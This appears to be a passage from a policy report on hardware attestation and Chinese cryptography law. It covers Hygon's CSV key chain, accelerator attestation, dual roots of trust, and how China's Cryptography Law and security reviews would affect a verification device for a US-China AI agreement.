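The listing did cut off technical help and new exports, even to HMC, in which AMD still owned 51%. Joint ownership gives a company little protection against a decision by one owner's government. If the United States and China had a jointly owned company build verification hardware, they would need to exempt it from export controls in advance, or either government could halt repairs and new supplies during a dispute.

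### Hygon without AMD

Hygon survived as a business after the listing, although Cutress and Wilson thought the project was dead because HMC could no longer order chips from GlobalFoundries. THATIC, by then renamed Hygon Information Technology, went public in Shanghai in August 2022. In its share-listing notice (海光信息, 2022), Hygon said that AMD had stopped providing technical services and that Hygon had developed its later products itself. It was still using the AMD licence and said nothing had restricted that use. Its first two processor generations, Hygon 1 and Hygon 2, were on sale by the end of 2021, along with an accelerator chip. Hygon has since introduced third and fourth generations, which include the 64-core C86-7490.

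It is difficult to judge how far these chips have moved away from Zen. Hygon could hardly have developed a successor from floorplans alone, so it must have learned more than Cutress and Wilson describe, either through its share in HMC, under the 2017 agreement or by studying the chips itself. AMD had said its safeguards would stop the partners from reverse engineering its technology to develop future generations. But Sun Ninghui, head of the Academy of Sciences' computing institute, had compared Sugon's strategy with China's approach to high-speed trains, which was to import a foreign technology, absorb it and then improve on it. "That way, we no longer can be pulled around by our noses," O’Keeffe and Spegele quote him as saying.

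AMD's accounts suggest that its link with Hygon may continue. The *Segment Reporting* note lists licensing gains of $34 million in 2023, $48 million in 2024 and $67 million in 2025. In earlier years, AMD used this heading for income from the 2016 licence. If the recent gains are royalties from the same licence, Hygon is still selling chips based at least partly on AMD's design, and its sales are growing.

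Hygon lost 83 million yuan in 2019 and 39 million in 2020, then made a profit of 327 million in 2021 on revenue of 2.31 billion. The dividend figures in its annual report for 2025 (海光信息, 2026) imply a profit of about 2.54 billion yuan, nearly eight times the 2021 figure. Government preferences for domestic processors have helped. Profits alone do not show Hygon's share of the market.

Sugon remained the largest shareholder. It held 32.1% just before the listing, according to a broker's report by 缪 and 张 (2022), *国产 CPU 领军，受益于行业信创加速，成长空间广阔*. The 300 million new shares that Hygon issued cut this to about 28%. In June 2025 the two companies published a plan for Hygon to absorb Sugon through a share swap. The swap had not taken place by the end of that year, when Hygon still had 2.32 billion shares, the same number as after its listing.

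Hygon depends on outside foundries, and it warned investors in its listing notice that these might run short of capacity. It is harder to establish which foundry makes its current chips. The answer matters because a Chinese foundry would put manufacturing under Chinese control, while a foreign one would leave Hygon exposed to tampering and another cut in supply.

### Which points of control moved

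| Point of control | Under the licence, 2016 to 2019 | After June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Chinese, though AMD's engineers could veto design changes | Chinese |
| Root key and certificates | Not clear from AMD's accounts of the deal | Hygon |
| Firmware-signing key | Not clear from AMD's accounts of the deal | Very probably Hygon, since AMD no longer provides support |
| Manufacture | AMD's design, ordered by HMC and made by GlobalFoundries; Hygon packaged the chips | Hygon's design, based on AMD's; foundry uncertain |
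| Official approval | China decided whether the chips could be sold and used there | China, while the United States restricts exports to Hygon |

The licence gave China the algorithms early, but they gave it little control over a chip that was still designed and made outside the country. The arrangement that protected AMD's secrets also limited what Hygon could check. An engineer with a floorplan can see where the security processor sits but can't tell whether its circuits contain a hidden command. Chinese users of the first generation had to trust AMD's engineers and GlobalFoundries much as EPYC buyers did.

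The Entity List then pushed Hygon towards the independence that China wanted. AMD could no longer help write Hygon's firmware or review its designs, so Hygon had to do both itself. When researchers find a weakness in Zen, the design Hygon inherited from AMD, Hygon has to work out whether its own versions are affected, then write and sign a fix without AMD's help.

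## 2018 to 2026: attestation under Chinese keys, from Hygon processors to AI accelerators

Once AMD stopped helping, Hygon had to write its own firmware and attest its own chips. In AMD's design, every attestation leads back to a root key that AMD holds, so a Chinese bank checking a server would have relied on an American company. Hygon kept most of the design and replaced the keys. According to a white paper from OpenAnolis, a Chinese open-source community that develops a version of Linux, Chinese policies on domestic technology, data security and compliance call for a domestically controlled root of trust in processors that protect data while working on it. Intel and Arm helped found the community's council, and the white paper covers foreign technologies alongside Hygon's.

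### AMD's original scheme

AMD presented its SEV technology in 2016 for customers who rent computers from cloud providers. A cloud server runs many customers' virtual machines under a program called a hypervisor, which can normally read all their memory. With SEV, the security processor creates a separate key for each virtual machine. Circuits in the memory controller encrypt data with AES-128 on its way to memory and decrypt it on the way back. The keys stay inside the security processor, so the provider sees only encrypted data.

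Customers also need to know that the encryption is on. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (Buhren, Werling and Seifert, 2019) describes how AMD's first EPYC server chips let customers check this. The security processor hashed the virtual machine's initial memory and sent the hash to the customer over an encrypted channel. If the hash matched the customer's own, the customer sent back a secret the virtual machine needed, such as the key to its disk.

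A chain of certificates showed that the channel led to a real AMD chip. AMD's root key certified an intermediate key, which certified a key unique to the chip. The chip derived that key from secrets stored in its fuses, circuits that the manufacturer can set only once. Customers could download the certificates from an AMD server by giving the chip's identifier.

AMD also signed firmware with the root key. According to *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), the security processor used the root's public half to check its own operating system and the SEV firmware. AMD's Zen 3 server chips introduced a different key for the SEV firmware. On the earlier chips, AMD held two of the five points of control through one key pair.

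### What Hygon replaced

Hygon calls its version of the technology China Secure Virtualization (CSV). Hygon's names for its keys appear in *csv-rs 0.1.0*, its open-source library for requesting and checking attestations.

| | AMD's SEV, as of 2019 | Hygon's CSV |
|---|---|---|
| Root key | AMD Root Key | Hygon Root Key (HRK) |
| Intermediate key | AMD SEV Signing Key | Hygon Signing Key (HSK) |
| Key unique to one chip | Chip Endorsement Key | Chip Endorsement Key (CEK) |
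| Key that the firmware generates | Platform Endorsement Key | Platform Endorsement Key (PEK) |
| Signatures | RSA and ECDSA | SM2 |
| Hashes | SHA-256 | SM3 |
| Memory encryption | AES-128 | SM4 |

Each key in Hygon's column signs the certificate of the one below it, and the PEK signs the attestation report. The CEK corresponds to a TPM's endorsement key and the PEK to its attestation key. As in AMD's scheme, the server's owner can also sign the PEK with its own certificate authority, which shows who owns the machine. Hygon took the root certificate from its website and built a copy into the library.

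The software still shows that CSV's design came from SEV. In openEuler's *Support request attestation report from CSV guest*, Linux recognises CSV by the same processor flag as SEV.

### The three generations of CSV

Xin Jiang's *Add HYGON secure virtualization description* describes how the technology developed. The first generation encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key. The second, CSV2, also encrypts the contents of the processor's registers, which hold the values a program is working on. Otherwise, the hypervisor could read those values whenever it paused the virtual machine.

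Even when memory is encrypted, the hypervisor can rearrange data that it can't read. It normally manages the table that translates each virtual machine's memory addresses into physical locations, so it could point an address at the wrong encrypted page or at an old copy of the right one.

The third generation, CSV3, moves this table out of the hypervisor's reach. The host hands a block of memory to the security processor, which assigns it to virtual machines and manages their tables. Only the security processor can configure the isolation circuits that block outside access to a virtual machine's private memory. A virtual machine can still exchange data with the host by asking the security processor to mark certain pages as shared.

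Isolation makes the server less flexible. The operator has to reserve memory for CSV3 when the server starts. The default is none, and the maximum is 80%. In Jiang's example, a server with 64 GB reserves half, so a virtual machine of an earlier generation can't use more than the other 32 GB.

CSV3 also gives more power to the security processor. openEuler's *CSV3 patch series part 1* includes two debugging commands, one that reads a virtual machine's memory and one that reads its saved registers. Customers can forbid debugging, but the security processor's firmware enforces the ban, so whoever signs that firmware could remove the ban.

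### One attestation from challenge to check

Suppose a company in another country wants to know what a virtual machine on a Hygon server loaded. With the request and report formats in *csv-rs 0.1.0*, the exchange would run as follows:

1. The company, acting as verifier, sends a 64-byte challenge that contains a new random number.
2. Software in the virtual machine adds a 16-byte random number of its own and an SM3 hash of both values, which makes a request of 112 bytes.
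3. The hypervisor passes the request to the security processor. It could refuse to do so, but openEuler explains that it can neither read the resulting report nor forge one.
4. The security processor writes a report containing the challenge, an SM3 hash of the virtual machine's initial contents, and the policy that the customer set for it. It signs the report with the PEK and attaches the PEK's certificate and the chip's serial number.
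5. The virtual machine sends all of this to the verifier, who uses the serial number to obtain the chip's HSK and CEK certificates from Hygon.
6. The verifier checks each signature from the HRK down to the report. It then compares the challenge, hash and policy with the values it expected.

The policy is a 32-bit number whose bits allow or forbid particular actions. Bit 0 forbids debugging, bit 1 forbids sharing keys with other virtual machines, bit 2 requires CSV2, and bit 3 forbids moving the virtual machine to another server. A customer who wants all four sets the policy to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. If the report shows 14, the host is allowed to debug the virtual machine, so the verifier should reject it even if it loaded the right software. The security processor fixes the policy at launch, so the host can't relax it later.

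Hygon's original report format includes only one measurement, taken at launch. yangge (2025) explains in *Add coco measurement capabilities for the CSV3 virtual machine* that the security processor keeps five measurement registers for every CSV3 virtual machine. The first always holds the launch hash. The virtual machine's firmware can use the others to record code and data that it loads later, much as a PC's firmware uses a TPM. Hygon's extended report format includes all five registers.

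The extended format also includes the build number of the security processor's firmware, which the original format omits, so a verifier can reject firmware with known flaws. However, the firmware reports its own build number, so a forger with a chip's private keys could write any number into a report and sign it.

### What a foreign verifier would have to trust

The verifier would not need Chinese hardware or any secret information. The Chinese algorithms are public, and anyone can inspect the library's source code or write a replacement. The verifier would need the HRK certificate, the certificates for the particular chip, and the expected hash of the virtual machine. It could collect the chip's certificates when the owner installs the server, so Hygon could not withhold them later.

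A foreign government would still have to trust Hygon with the root key, firmware and chip design, and trust the foundry to make the chip as designed. It would worry that Beijing might order Hygon to misuse its control, just as Chinese officials could worry about Washington's influence over AMD.

Replacing the keys benefited Chinese users. AMD can't revoke a Hygon server's certificates, and an American export order can't cut off the service that issues them. But the vendor, now a Chinese company instead of an American one, has no less power over the root of trust than before.

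### Reports from AI accelerators

A report from the main processor does not cover the accelerators that train AI models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a common Western arrangement. An Intel processor signs one report about the virtual machine and an Nvidia accelerator signs another about itself, so the verifier relies on two American companies. The connection between the processor and the accelerator is encrypted, and the accelerator releases its session keys only after the attestation chain is verified.

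Hygon makes both processors and accelerators, which it calls DCUs, so its customers can rely on one company for both. Hygon's library sends a 64-byte value to each DCU and collects a signed report from each. It then checks that the report contains the value it sent and follows the signatures from the HRK through the HSK and CEK to the report, with no PEK in the chain.

A successful check shows that a genuine DCU answered a recent challenge, but an arms-control inspector would want to know more. The function that checks reports does not compare any measurement with an approved value or look for revoked certificates, so the library's users must add those checks. It also does not link an accelerator to a particular server or virtual machine. The function that collects reports skips any DCU whose identifier it can't read, so eight valid reports do not prove that the server has only eight accelerators.

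*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), from Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zurich, proposes a different design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. It criticizes Nvidia's approach for also requiring a protected environment on the main processor. In the proposed design, the accelerator is the only part of the server that the customer has to trust. The customer's model and data stay encrypted until they reach the accelerator, which attests to its own state and to the tasks it receives. A prototype built on a modified Ascend 910A ran Llama language models with little loss of speed.

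This is closer to what an AI agreement would need. Unlike a hash of a boot loader, a report on the accelerator's tasks describes AI work directly, and the verifier would not have to trust the main processor's maker. The verifier would still have to trust Huawei, however, and the prototype is a research project on an old chip.

Huawei's commercial products take the more conventional approach of starting protection with the main processor. Kunpeng's documentation for the new Kunpeng 950 server processor describes a kit based on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, which isolates virtual machines somewhat as CSV3 does. The kit provides remote attestation, speeds up the Chinese algorithms, and can bring a device such as an accelerator into a virtual machine's protected environment. The documentation lists protecting AI models as a use. According to Kunpeng's *What's New*, in March 2026 Huawei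 updated its confidential computing documentation with a guide on bringing GPUs into such an environment.

The documentation for the Kunpeng 950 kit does not mention Ascend, so it is unclear whether Huawei's current accelerators can sign their own attestation reports. Epoch AI identifies the Ascend 950 as Huawei's flagship AI chip for 2026. According to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, Huawei planned two versions and scheduled the training version, which would matter most to a verifier, for the last quarter of 2026.

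### Two roots in one machine

Some Chinese engineers have tried to reduce the processor vendor's power by adding a TPM. *CCxTrust* (Shang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls the root inside a processor a "black box", because customers have to accept the vendor's root certificate and can't manage it themselves. It calls the TPM's root a "white box" and treats it as more flexible. The proposed system measures the machine separately from each root and combines the results in one report.

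Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences built a prototype on an AMD server with a TPM. Combining attestation reports made the process 24% more efficient, while a protected TPM for virtual machines ran about 16% slower than a standard one. The server operator controls a single certificate authority that certifies both the TPM and the processor. Once a server is registered, the operator can check the processor's signatures without following AMD's certificate chain each time. This reduces daily reliance on AMD but creates a new authority that could certify a false machine.

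A similar system, a description of which the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) published in October 2025, is in commercial use on Hygon processors. The physical TPM holds an attestation key that an independent authority has certified. Each virtual machine has a virtual TPM, a program that performs a TPM's functions. The physical TPM and the authority together issue a certificate for the virtual TPM's key. The verifier uses this certificate chain to check the virtual TPM's report, and the vendor's chain to check the processor's own report. The first version runs on CSV, and the developers are working on support for AMD and Intel.

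How much the second root helps depends on what has gone wrong.

| Problem | With the processor's report alone | With both reports |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has copied a chip's private endorsement key | A forged report passes from any computer | The forger also needs a certified TPM |
| The TPM's certificate authority is dishonest | No effect | The processor's report still has to pass |
| The security processor's firmware is dishonest | A false report passes | A false report may still pass |

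The last row is difficult because the virtual TPM runs in memory that the processor protects. Malicious firmware in the security processor could change the virtual TPM's measurements before it signs them, and the physical TPM could not detect the change. Shang and colleagues do not claim to solve this, because their analysis assumes that both the processor's hardware and the TPM are sound.

These systems show that one server can support two roots under different organisations with little overhead. But in both cases the organisation that runs the servers chooses the second root, and no foreign government takes part. A report signed jointly by two states' roots would have to be reliable even if one state controlled the processor and was trying to deceive the other.

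### Have researchers tested Hygon's chips for AMD's flaws?

AMD's early security processors had serious weaknesses. Buhren and colleagues extracted private endorsement keys from first-generation EPYC chips and showed that a key from one chip could undermine attestation on others. AMD had fixed the firmware, but these chips still accepted older versions, and the researchers concluded that software alone could not solve the problem. *faulTPM* (2023) cites another flaw in the start-up code, which probably affects all of AMD's Zen 1 processors. AMD can't repair this flaw because the code is permanently fixed in the chip.

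Hygon may have copied these flaws along with the Zen 1 design, or removed them when it changed the security processor's code to use its own keys and algorithms. There appears to be no public test of either flaw on a Hygon chip, so it is unclear whether they affect attestation from Hygon's early chips.

Evidence about other flaws is indirect. In 2023 Linux developers protected Hygon chips against Inception, a weakness in the main cores of AMD's Zen processors. Phoronix's *Linux Now Mitigating Hygon CPUs For Inception/SRSO Vulnerability* explains that people assumed Hygon had the flaw because its chips were based on Zen 1. The fix took one line of code and came more than a month after the flaw became public.

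After the discovery of StackWarp, a flaw that affects the newest generation of AMD's SEV, analysts made the opposite claim, that Hygon's chips were unaffected. Ben Jiang of the South China Morning Post reported their view and presented this as progress in China's self-reliance. Hygon's *海光处理器免疫 StackWarp 漏洞的说明* argues that its chips do not contain that version of SEV, and that a useful attack would require changing a virtual machine's memory tables, which CSV3 prevents the host from doing. The argument is plausible, but Hygon gives no test results, and its detailed explanation covers only CSV3, not the two earlier generations.

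Hygon's newer processors may have less in common with AMD's. TechRadar's *Chinese CPU vendor swaps AMD Zen architecture for homegrown one* reports that Hygon describes the design of its fifth-generation server chip as self-developed. If that is accurate, the chip is less likely to have old AMD flaws, but years of public testing of AMD's processors also reveal less about it. AMD (2026) published another set of fixes for its own security processor in May, after reports from outside researchers and its own staff.

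Outsiders can test Chinese processors if they obtain them. In August 2026, German researchers showed that several processors from another Chinese company, Loongson, could leak encryption keys and other data between programs. SC Media's *Loongson processors vulnerable to LoongLeak cache attack* (2026) reports that Loongson had fixed the flaw in its 3A6000 model, but owners of affected chips would have to replace them or turn off a feature that lets each core run two tasks at once. A foreign government considering Hygon's chips for verification could commission similar tests of their security processor.

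## 2020 to 2026: the Cryptography Law and foreign keys and algorithms

A Chinese company that buys a Hygon server gets attestations under Chinese keys, but in most cases the law would also let it rely on American keys. China's 1999 order banned nearly all foreign cryptography. *商用密码的出口合规之路*, a guide for exporters by Wu, Ma and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun, quotes the order's rule that nobody may sell foreign cryptographic products. The Cryptography Law, in force since 1 January 2020, contains no such rule, though many people believe that China bans all foreign cryptography. Its strictest controls apply to state secrets, a short list of imports, and critical information infrastructure, which is the set of networks and systems that Chinese law places under stricter security duties.

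### What the law covers

The National People's Congress' *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019) divides cryptography into three classes. Core cryptography protects state secrets up to the level of top secret, and common cryptography protects those up to the level of secret. Both classes are themselves state secrets, which in practice leaves no room for foreign products. Commercial cryptography protects all other information, and any company or person may use it. As in 1999, the law's definition includes "security authentication" as well as encryption, so it can cover attestation.

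Makers of commercial cryptography used to need a government certificate for each model. The new law made certification voluntary for most products, as Inside Privacy's *China Issued the Commercial Encryption Product Certification Catalogue* explains. Certification remains compulsory for products that affect national security, people's livelihoods or the public interest and are listed in an official catalogue of critical network equipment and specialised security products. If anyone sells such a product without a certificate, the authorities can confiscate the goods and the income from them, and fine the seller up to three times that income.

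Government departments must treat foreign-invested companies equally and may not use administrative means to force them to transfer cryptographic technology. This protection does not extend to the algorithms the companies use. An American company that builds a chip with SM2 has the same right to a certificate as Hygon. If the chip offers only ECDSA, the company can still apply, but the test is written for Chinese algorithms. In May 2020, the State Cryptography Administration (国家密码管理局) and the market regulator published the first list of products for voluntary certification, which matches product types mainly with Chinese cryptography standards.

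The law also forbids officials to demand source code from companies or from the laboratories that test their products, but it does not stop the laboratories from asking companies for it. A company that wants a certificate may therefore have to show its code to a laboratory approved by the State Cryptography Administration, though the laboratory must keep trade secrets confidential.

### Critical information infrastructure

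Operators of critical infrastructure have much less freedom. The State Cryptography Administration and two other agencies set out their duties in rules that took effect on 1 August 2025. Every commercial cryptographic product in their systems must have passed testing and certification, and the Administration must have examined and approved the algorithms, protocols and key management methods. Operators must also have each system's overall use of cryptography assessed before the system starts operating and at least once a year afterwards. A new system that fails the assessment may not start operating, but an existing one can keep running while the operator fixes it and takes steps to keep it secure.

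The 2025 rules do not require Chinese algorithms, and they forbid inspectors from making an operator buy a particular brand. The preference for Chinese algorithms comes from the assessment, which the State Cryptography Administration defines as a check on whether a system's use of cryptography is compliant, correct and effective. In *企业数字化转型过程中涉及境外商用密码产品的合规之道*, a guide to using foreign cryptographic products, Fu, Zhou and Tan of the law firm King & Wood Mallesons explain that assessors rely on the standard GB/T 39786-2021, which calls for algorithms that meet Chinese national and industry standards. Regulators and testing bodies told the lawyers, who had not named their client, that a product without Chinese algorithms might well fail, depending on the technical evaluation and the experts' opinion.

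GB/T 39786 is a recommended standard, but operators that must pass an assessment based on it before opening a system have little choice about following it. atsec's *Update on the IT Security Standards in China* counted 339 national security standards in June 2022, of which one was mandatory.

Two more standards are in draft. In December 2025 the national committee for security standards opened a consultation on a draft for cryptographic modules. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on standard security requirements* summarises the draft, which sets four levels of security for hardware, software and firmware. On 20 November 2026 the committee published another draft, on the use of cryptography in critical information infrastructure. According to ChinaTechNews' *China Seeks Public Comment on National Cryptography Standard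 for Critical Infrastructure* (2026), it would turn existing law into technical, management and implementation requirements for operators.

### Imports and exports

In December 2020 the Ministry of Commerce, the State Cryptography Administration and the customs service published the lists of products that need a licence. The import list has only four entries:

- encrypted telephones
- encrypted fax machines
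- "cipher machines", including plug-in cards, whose main function is cryptography and which encrypt at 10 gigabits per second or more
- devices that mainly provide encrypted network connections (VPNs) at the same speed or more

In the announcement, the signing-speed test applies only to exports, although KPMG's *New Year Brings New Chinese Trade Controls on Cryptography* (2021) suggests that a fast enough rate of signing can also bring an import under control. The export list is longer and includes some security chips that the import list omits. A TPM is also far too slow to count as a cipher machine. The chip that caused trouble for Hewlett-Packard and Dell in 2006 would therefore not need an import licence today.

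Both lists exempt cryptography in mass consumer products. How they apply to downloaded software is unclear. Fu, Zhou and Tan report that commerce officials disagree about whether a download counts as an import, while the customs service regards downloads as outside its authority. The lists are still part of the wider licensing system for goods with both civilian and military uses. ChemRadar's *China-Catalogue of Dual-Use Items and Technologies* (2026) confirms that this year's list of licensed goods covers items controlled under the Cryptography Law.

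| Legal position | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Forbidden | Using commercial cryptography, Chinese or foreign, to protect state secrets |
| Allowed with a licence, certificate or other approval | Importing the four listed kinds of device; selling products in the compulsory catalogue; using cryptographic products and algorithms in critical information infrastructure |
| Favoured but not required by the law itself | Chinese algorithms, which the standards for assessments and security grades call for; voluntary certificates, which a buyer can ask for in a tender |
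| Allowed without special permission | Foreign cryptography in consumer products and in most private systems |

### An American key in a private data centre

Suppose a Chinese company imports an AI accelerator from the United States. The accelerator signs its attestations with a 256-bit ECDSA key that its American maker has certified. Both governments permit the sale.

The importer probably doesn't need a cryptography licence, because an accelerator's main function is to compute, so it is not a cipher machine. This matters because the key exceeds the list's 128-bit minimum for elliptic curves, and an accelerator that encrypts its connection to the processor may well do so at more than 10 gigabits per second. The exemption for consumer products would not help, because few consumers buy data-centre accelerators. Under the revised Regulations on Commercial Cryptography, customs officers who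 have evidence that a product may be on the list can question the importer and ask the Ministry of Commerce for a ruling. They hold the goods in the meantime, so the importer may face a delay even if the product needs no licence.

The seller would need a certificate only if the product were in the compulsory catalogue. An accelerator card is unlikely to be listed, but the server that houses it might be, since atsec lists a server testing standard in the category of critical network equipment.

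The buyer needs no permit to use the accelerator. Fu, Zhou and Tan find that there has been no general approval requirement for foreign cryptography since the 2017 reforms.

The company's data centre may still have a grade under China's five-level security system, and from the second level upwards the main standard calls for cryptographic technology that meets Chinese standards and has official approval. It is unclear whether this applies to a key that the accelerator's maker built in and the company does not use to protect its own data. The company could encrypt its files and connections with SM4 and argue that this meets the standard whatever the accelerator uses. If officials disagreed, they would first order a correction. The fine for refusing is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, small compared with the price of a server full of accelerators.

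The government designates critical infrastructure by what a system does, so a privately owned system can qualify. If the government designated this data centre, the company would face the same questions as a state power company.

### The same accelerator in a power company

The company now sells the accelerator to a state power company, which installs it in a system that helps run the grid. In this case, the government has designated the system as critical infrastructure. Energy is one of the sectors in which it makes such designations, though it need not designate every computer a power company owns.

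The accelerator is already in the country, so there is no new import question. Under the 2025 rules, it needs a certificate if it is a "commercial cryptography product", which is harder to settle. The accelerator could be read as a computing product with some cryptography inside, like most modern electronics. But the legal definition covers products used for authentication, and attestation authenticates the accelerator. The certification list of May 2020 also describes cryptographic cards as plug-in boards that perform cryptographic operations and protect their own security. Read literally, that description fits many AI accelerators. The import list depends on a product's main function, but the 2025 rules have no such test.

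The algorithm is a problem under either reading, because the rules require approval of the infrastructure's cryptographic technology as well as certification of products. The State Cryptography Administration could in principle approve ECDSA, but it would also have to approve the key management, in which the American maker creates the key, certifies it and can revoke the certificate. A Chinese regulator that has spent two decades trying to avoid this kind of dependence would probably object more to the American root key than to ECDSA itself.

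The next step is the assessment, which a new system must pass before it can start. If the power company adds the accelerator to a system that is already running, the rules clearly require the next yearly assessment but are unclear on whether the company needs an extra one first.

The power company must also consider whether the purchase needs a separate national security review. The penalties suggest that the government takes this review more seriously than the duty to use cryptography as required. For an order worth 50 million yuan, using the accelerators without a required review could cost the company between 50 million and 500 million yuan. The maximum fine for failing to use cryptography as required is 1 million yuan.

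The power company's simplest solution would be to turn off the accelerator's attestation, if the maker allows this, and protect the server with a TCM and Chinese algorithms. The company could then argue that its infrastructure does not use the American key. This would be a sensible way to comply with Chinese law, but a foreign government that relied on the accelerator's reports would stop receiving them.

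### Quantum-resistant algorithms

The choice between SM2 and ECDSA may not matter for much longer, since a large quantum computer could break both. The TPM already has replacements in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which the US standardised, and China is looking for its own. NICCS's *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026), a set of slides from March, presents a public call for new commercial algorithms.

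The first candidates became public in September 2026. Ivezic (2026), in *NGCC Round 1*, counts 104 public findings in the first three days. An AI-assisted search found errors in the candidates' code on the first day, and researchers broke five of the designs on the second. Code errors are usually easy to fix, but a broken design may have to be abandoned. These early failures do not show that the programme is weak, since researchers also broke two candidates in the American competition, Rainbow and SIKE, and did so only in 2022, after years of study.

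State-owned companies are preparing to use the results. In August 2026 a group led by China Telecom and Shanghai Jiao Tong University launched PQMagic, an open-source project to develop domestic quantum-resistant algorithms for power grids, banks and telecoms networks, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Counterattacks Western Quantum Threats With New Open-Source Cryptography Engine* (2026).

The new process is much more open than the secret one behind SM2. A foreign government can study the candidates and try to break them before China chooses. But if China and the United States settle on different algorithms, their chips will again need extra software to check each other's signatures.

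### Approval for a treaty device

A device that verified compliance with an AI agreement inside a Chinese data centre would raise the same questions as the imported accelerator, but its owner could not solve the problem by turning off attestation.

A shared verification device would almost certainly need to support SM2 and SM3 to work in China's critical infrastructure. The United States would probably want ECDSA or ML-DSA as well, so the device could sign every report twice, once with each country's algorithm. Approved Chinese products could already combine Chinese and foreign algorithms. SM2 and 256-bit ECDSA signatures are each 64 bytes long, so using both would add only 64 bytes to a report. Quantum-resistant algorithms are harder to plan for because China has yet to choose one. A device built now would need a way to add China's choice later through a firmware update, and the two governments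 would have to agree on who could sign that update.

Two signatures also mean two keys, and a different country's authority could certify each one. Chinese law leaves it unclear whether a foreign authority could certify a device's key for use in critical infrastructure. The Regulations on Commercial Cryptography put the State Cryptography Administration in charge of the "trust sources" for electronic certification and instruct it to promote mutual recognition. China's Electronic Signature Law already allows the government to recognise foreign certificates under an agreement or on the basis of reciprocity. However, that law was written with the signatures of people and companies in mind, and neither text mentions keys inside chips.

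The approvals required would depend on what the device did. A device that only signed reports would be too slow to need an import licence. One that encrypted all the traffic between servers might count as a cipher machine, and the Ministry of Commerce can take 45 working days to decide on an application. If China made the devices and sent them to the United States, its export list could apply to chips that produce at least 50,000 signatures per second and to servers that manage keys for at least 10,000 devices. A large AI data centre can contain more than 10,000 accelerators. KPMG says a separate Chinese catalogue restricts the export of some cryptographic technology, so engineers might need permission to share a design even if they could ship the finished device freely.

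The device would then need a certificate from a Chinese body. American engineers could take part in the testing, since foreign-invested companies may apply to become testing laboratories. But an applicant must have existed for at least two years, so the two governments could not set up a joint laboratory and use it immediately. The limit on demands for source code would not stop the two governments from publishing the code or giving it to each other.

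State secrets are a more serious problem. If Beijing classified the details of an AI training run, a report with those details would contain state secrets. Chinese law would then require the report to be protected with core or common cryptography, which a foreign government could not inspect or use. The Central Military Commission also sets separate rules for the armed forces. Negotiators would have to either agree on a list of facts that China was willing to leave unclassified or exempt the reports from these requirements.

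Neither the Cryptography Law nor the 2023 regulations contain an exception for treaties. The State Cryptography Administration could do much without one, because its existing powers let it approve an algorithm or a way of managing keys. Under China's 1990 statute on concluding treaties, any agreement that contradicted the law would need ratification by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. That committee also adopted the Cryptography Law, so it has the authority to make an exception.

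There is some precedent for states agreeing on such rules. China has applied to join the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that generally bars governments from requiring a company to hand over private keys or use a particular algorithm as a condition of selling a commercial product. Zhao Dan (2025), a legal scholar in Shenzhen, argues in *国际经贸协定中密码技术产品保护规则新发展及中国因应* that China should follow these rules and refine its domestic ones to support its application. But the agreement lets governments set their own requirements for access to networks they own or control. An AI treaty would need to go further and require governments to admit a device with a foreign key to some of those networks.

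## 2014 to 2026: security reviews and exclusion of foreign chips

The power company in the last example also had to consider a national security review. Reviewers can consider the supplier, the supplier's government and the risk of a trade dispute, as well as the product. The Chinese government also keeps lists of approved products and gives state-owned companies unpublished instructions. These lists and instructions have probably kept out more foreign processors than formal reviews have.

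### From an announcement to a procedure

On 22 May 2014, six days after the notice against Windows 8, China's internet regulator announced that it would review important IT products used in systems that affected national security or the public interest. Reviewers would look for ways a supplier could control, disrupt or spy on its customers' systems, and the government would bar products that failed. The regulator, now called the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), did not set out a procedure.

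The National Security Law of 2015 gave these reviews a legal basis. Article 35 of the Cybersecurity Law, in force from June 2017, made them compulsory when operators of critical information infrastructure bought products that might affect national security. According to DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy, the reviews followed interim rules until twelve agencies issued the Cybersecurity Review Measures, which took effect on 1 June 2020.

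A revised version has been in force since 15 February 2022. *Translation* (Creemers and Webster, 2022) gives its text and explains how it came about. In 2021 the CAC opened a review of the ride-hailing company Didi just after Didi sold shares in the United States. At the time, the rules covered purchases of products and services, so it was unclear how they applied to a share sale. The revision later explicitly required online platforms with personal data on more than a million users to apply for review before listing abroad.

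### Who can start a review, and what reviewers examine

An infrastructure operator has to predict whether a product could affect national security. If so, it must apply for a review, either before signing the contract or under a contract that is conditional on the result. Any of the 13 agencies that run the system, including the State Cryptography Administration and the Ministry of State Security, can also ask for a review of a product it believes could affect national security, even if nobody is buying the product at the time. The request needs approval from the Central Commission for Cybersecurity and Informatization, a Communist Party body that Xi Jinping chairs.

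The measures give suppliers no way to apply. An American chipmaker therefore can't have a product cleared before it looks for Chinese customers.

The measures cover servers, high-performance computers, large-capacity storage, core network equipment, cloud services and anything else with an important influence on security. Reviewers consider:

- the risk that someone could use the product to control, disrupt or destroy infrastructure illegally
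- the harm to the operator if supplies stopped
- the product's security, openness and transparency, the variety of its sources, and the risk that politics, diplomacy or trade could interrupt supply
- whether the supplier obeys Chinese law
- the risk of theft, leaks or illegal export of important data
- the influence that foreign governments could gain through a share listing
- any other danger to the security of infrastructure, networks or data

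The first factor covers most of what a hostile holder of a firmware-signing key could do. A chip with no technical flaw could still fail on the supply factors if reviewers thought that Washington might stop its export, and each new American export control gives them more reason to think so. Operators must also get the supplier to promise not to cut off products or technical support "without reasonable grounds". The measures don't specify whether an order from the US government would count.

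### Time limits, secrecy and appeals

| Stage | Limit in working days |
|---|---|
| The review office decides whether an application needs a review | 10 |
| Preliminary review | 30, or 45 in a complicated case |
| Other agencies give their opinions | 15 |
| Special procedure, if the agencies disagree | Usually 90, with no limit on extensions |

A simple case should take no more than 55 working days, or 11 weeks. A complicated case in which the agencies disagree could take 10 + 45 + 15 + 90 = 160 working days, or 32 weeks, before any extension. Time that companies spend supplying extra documents does not count toward these totals.

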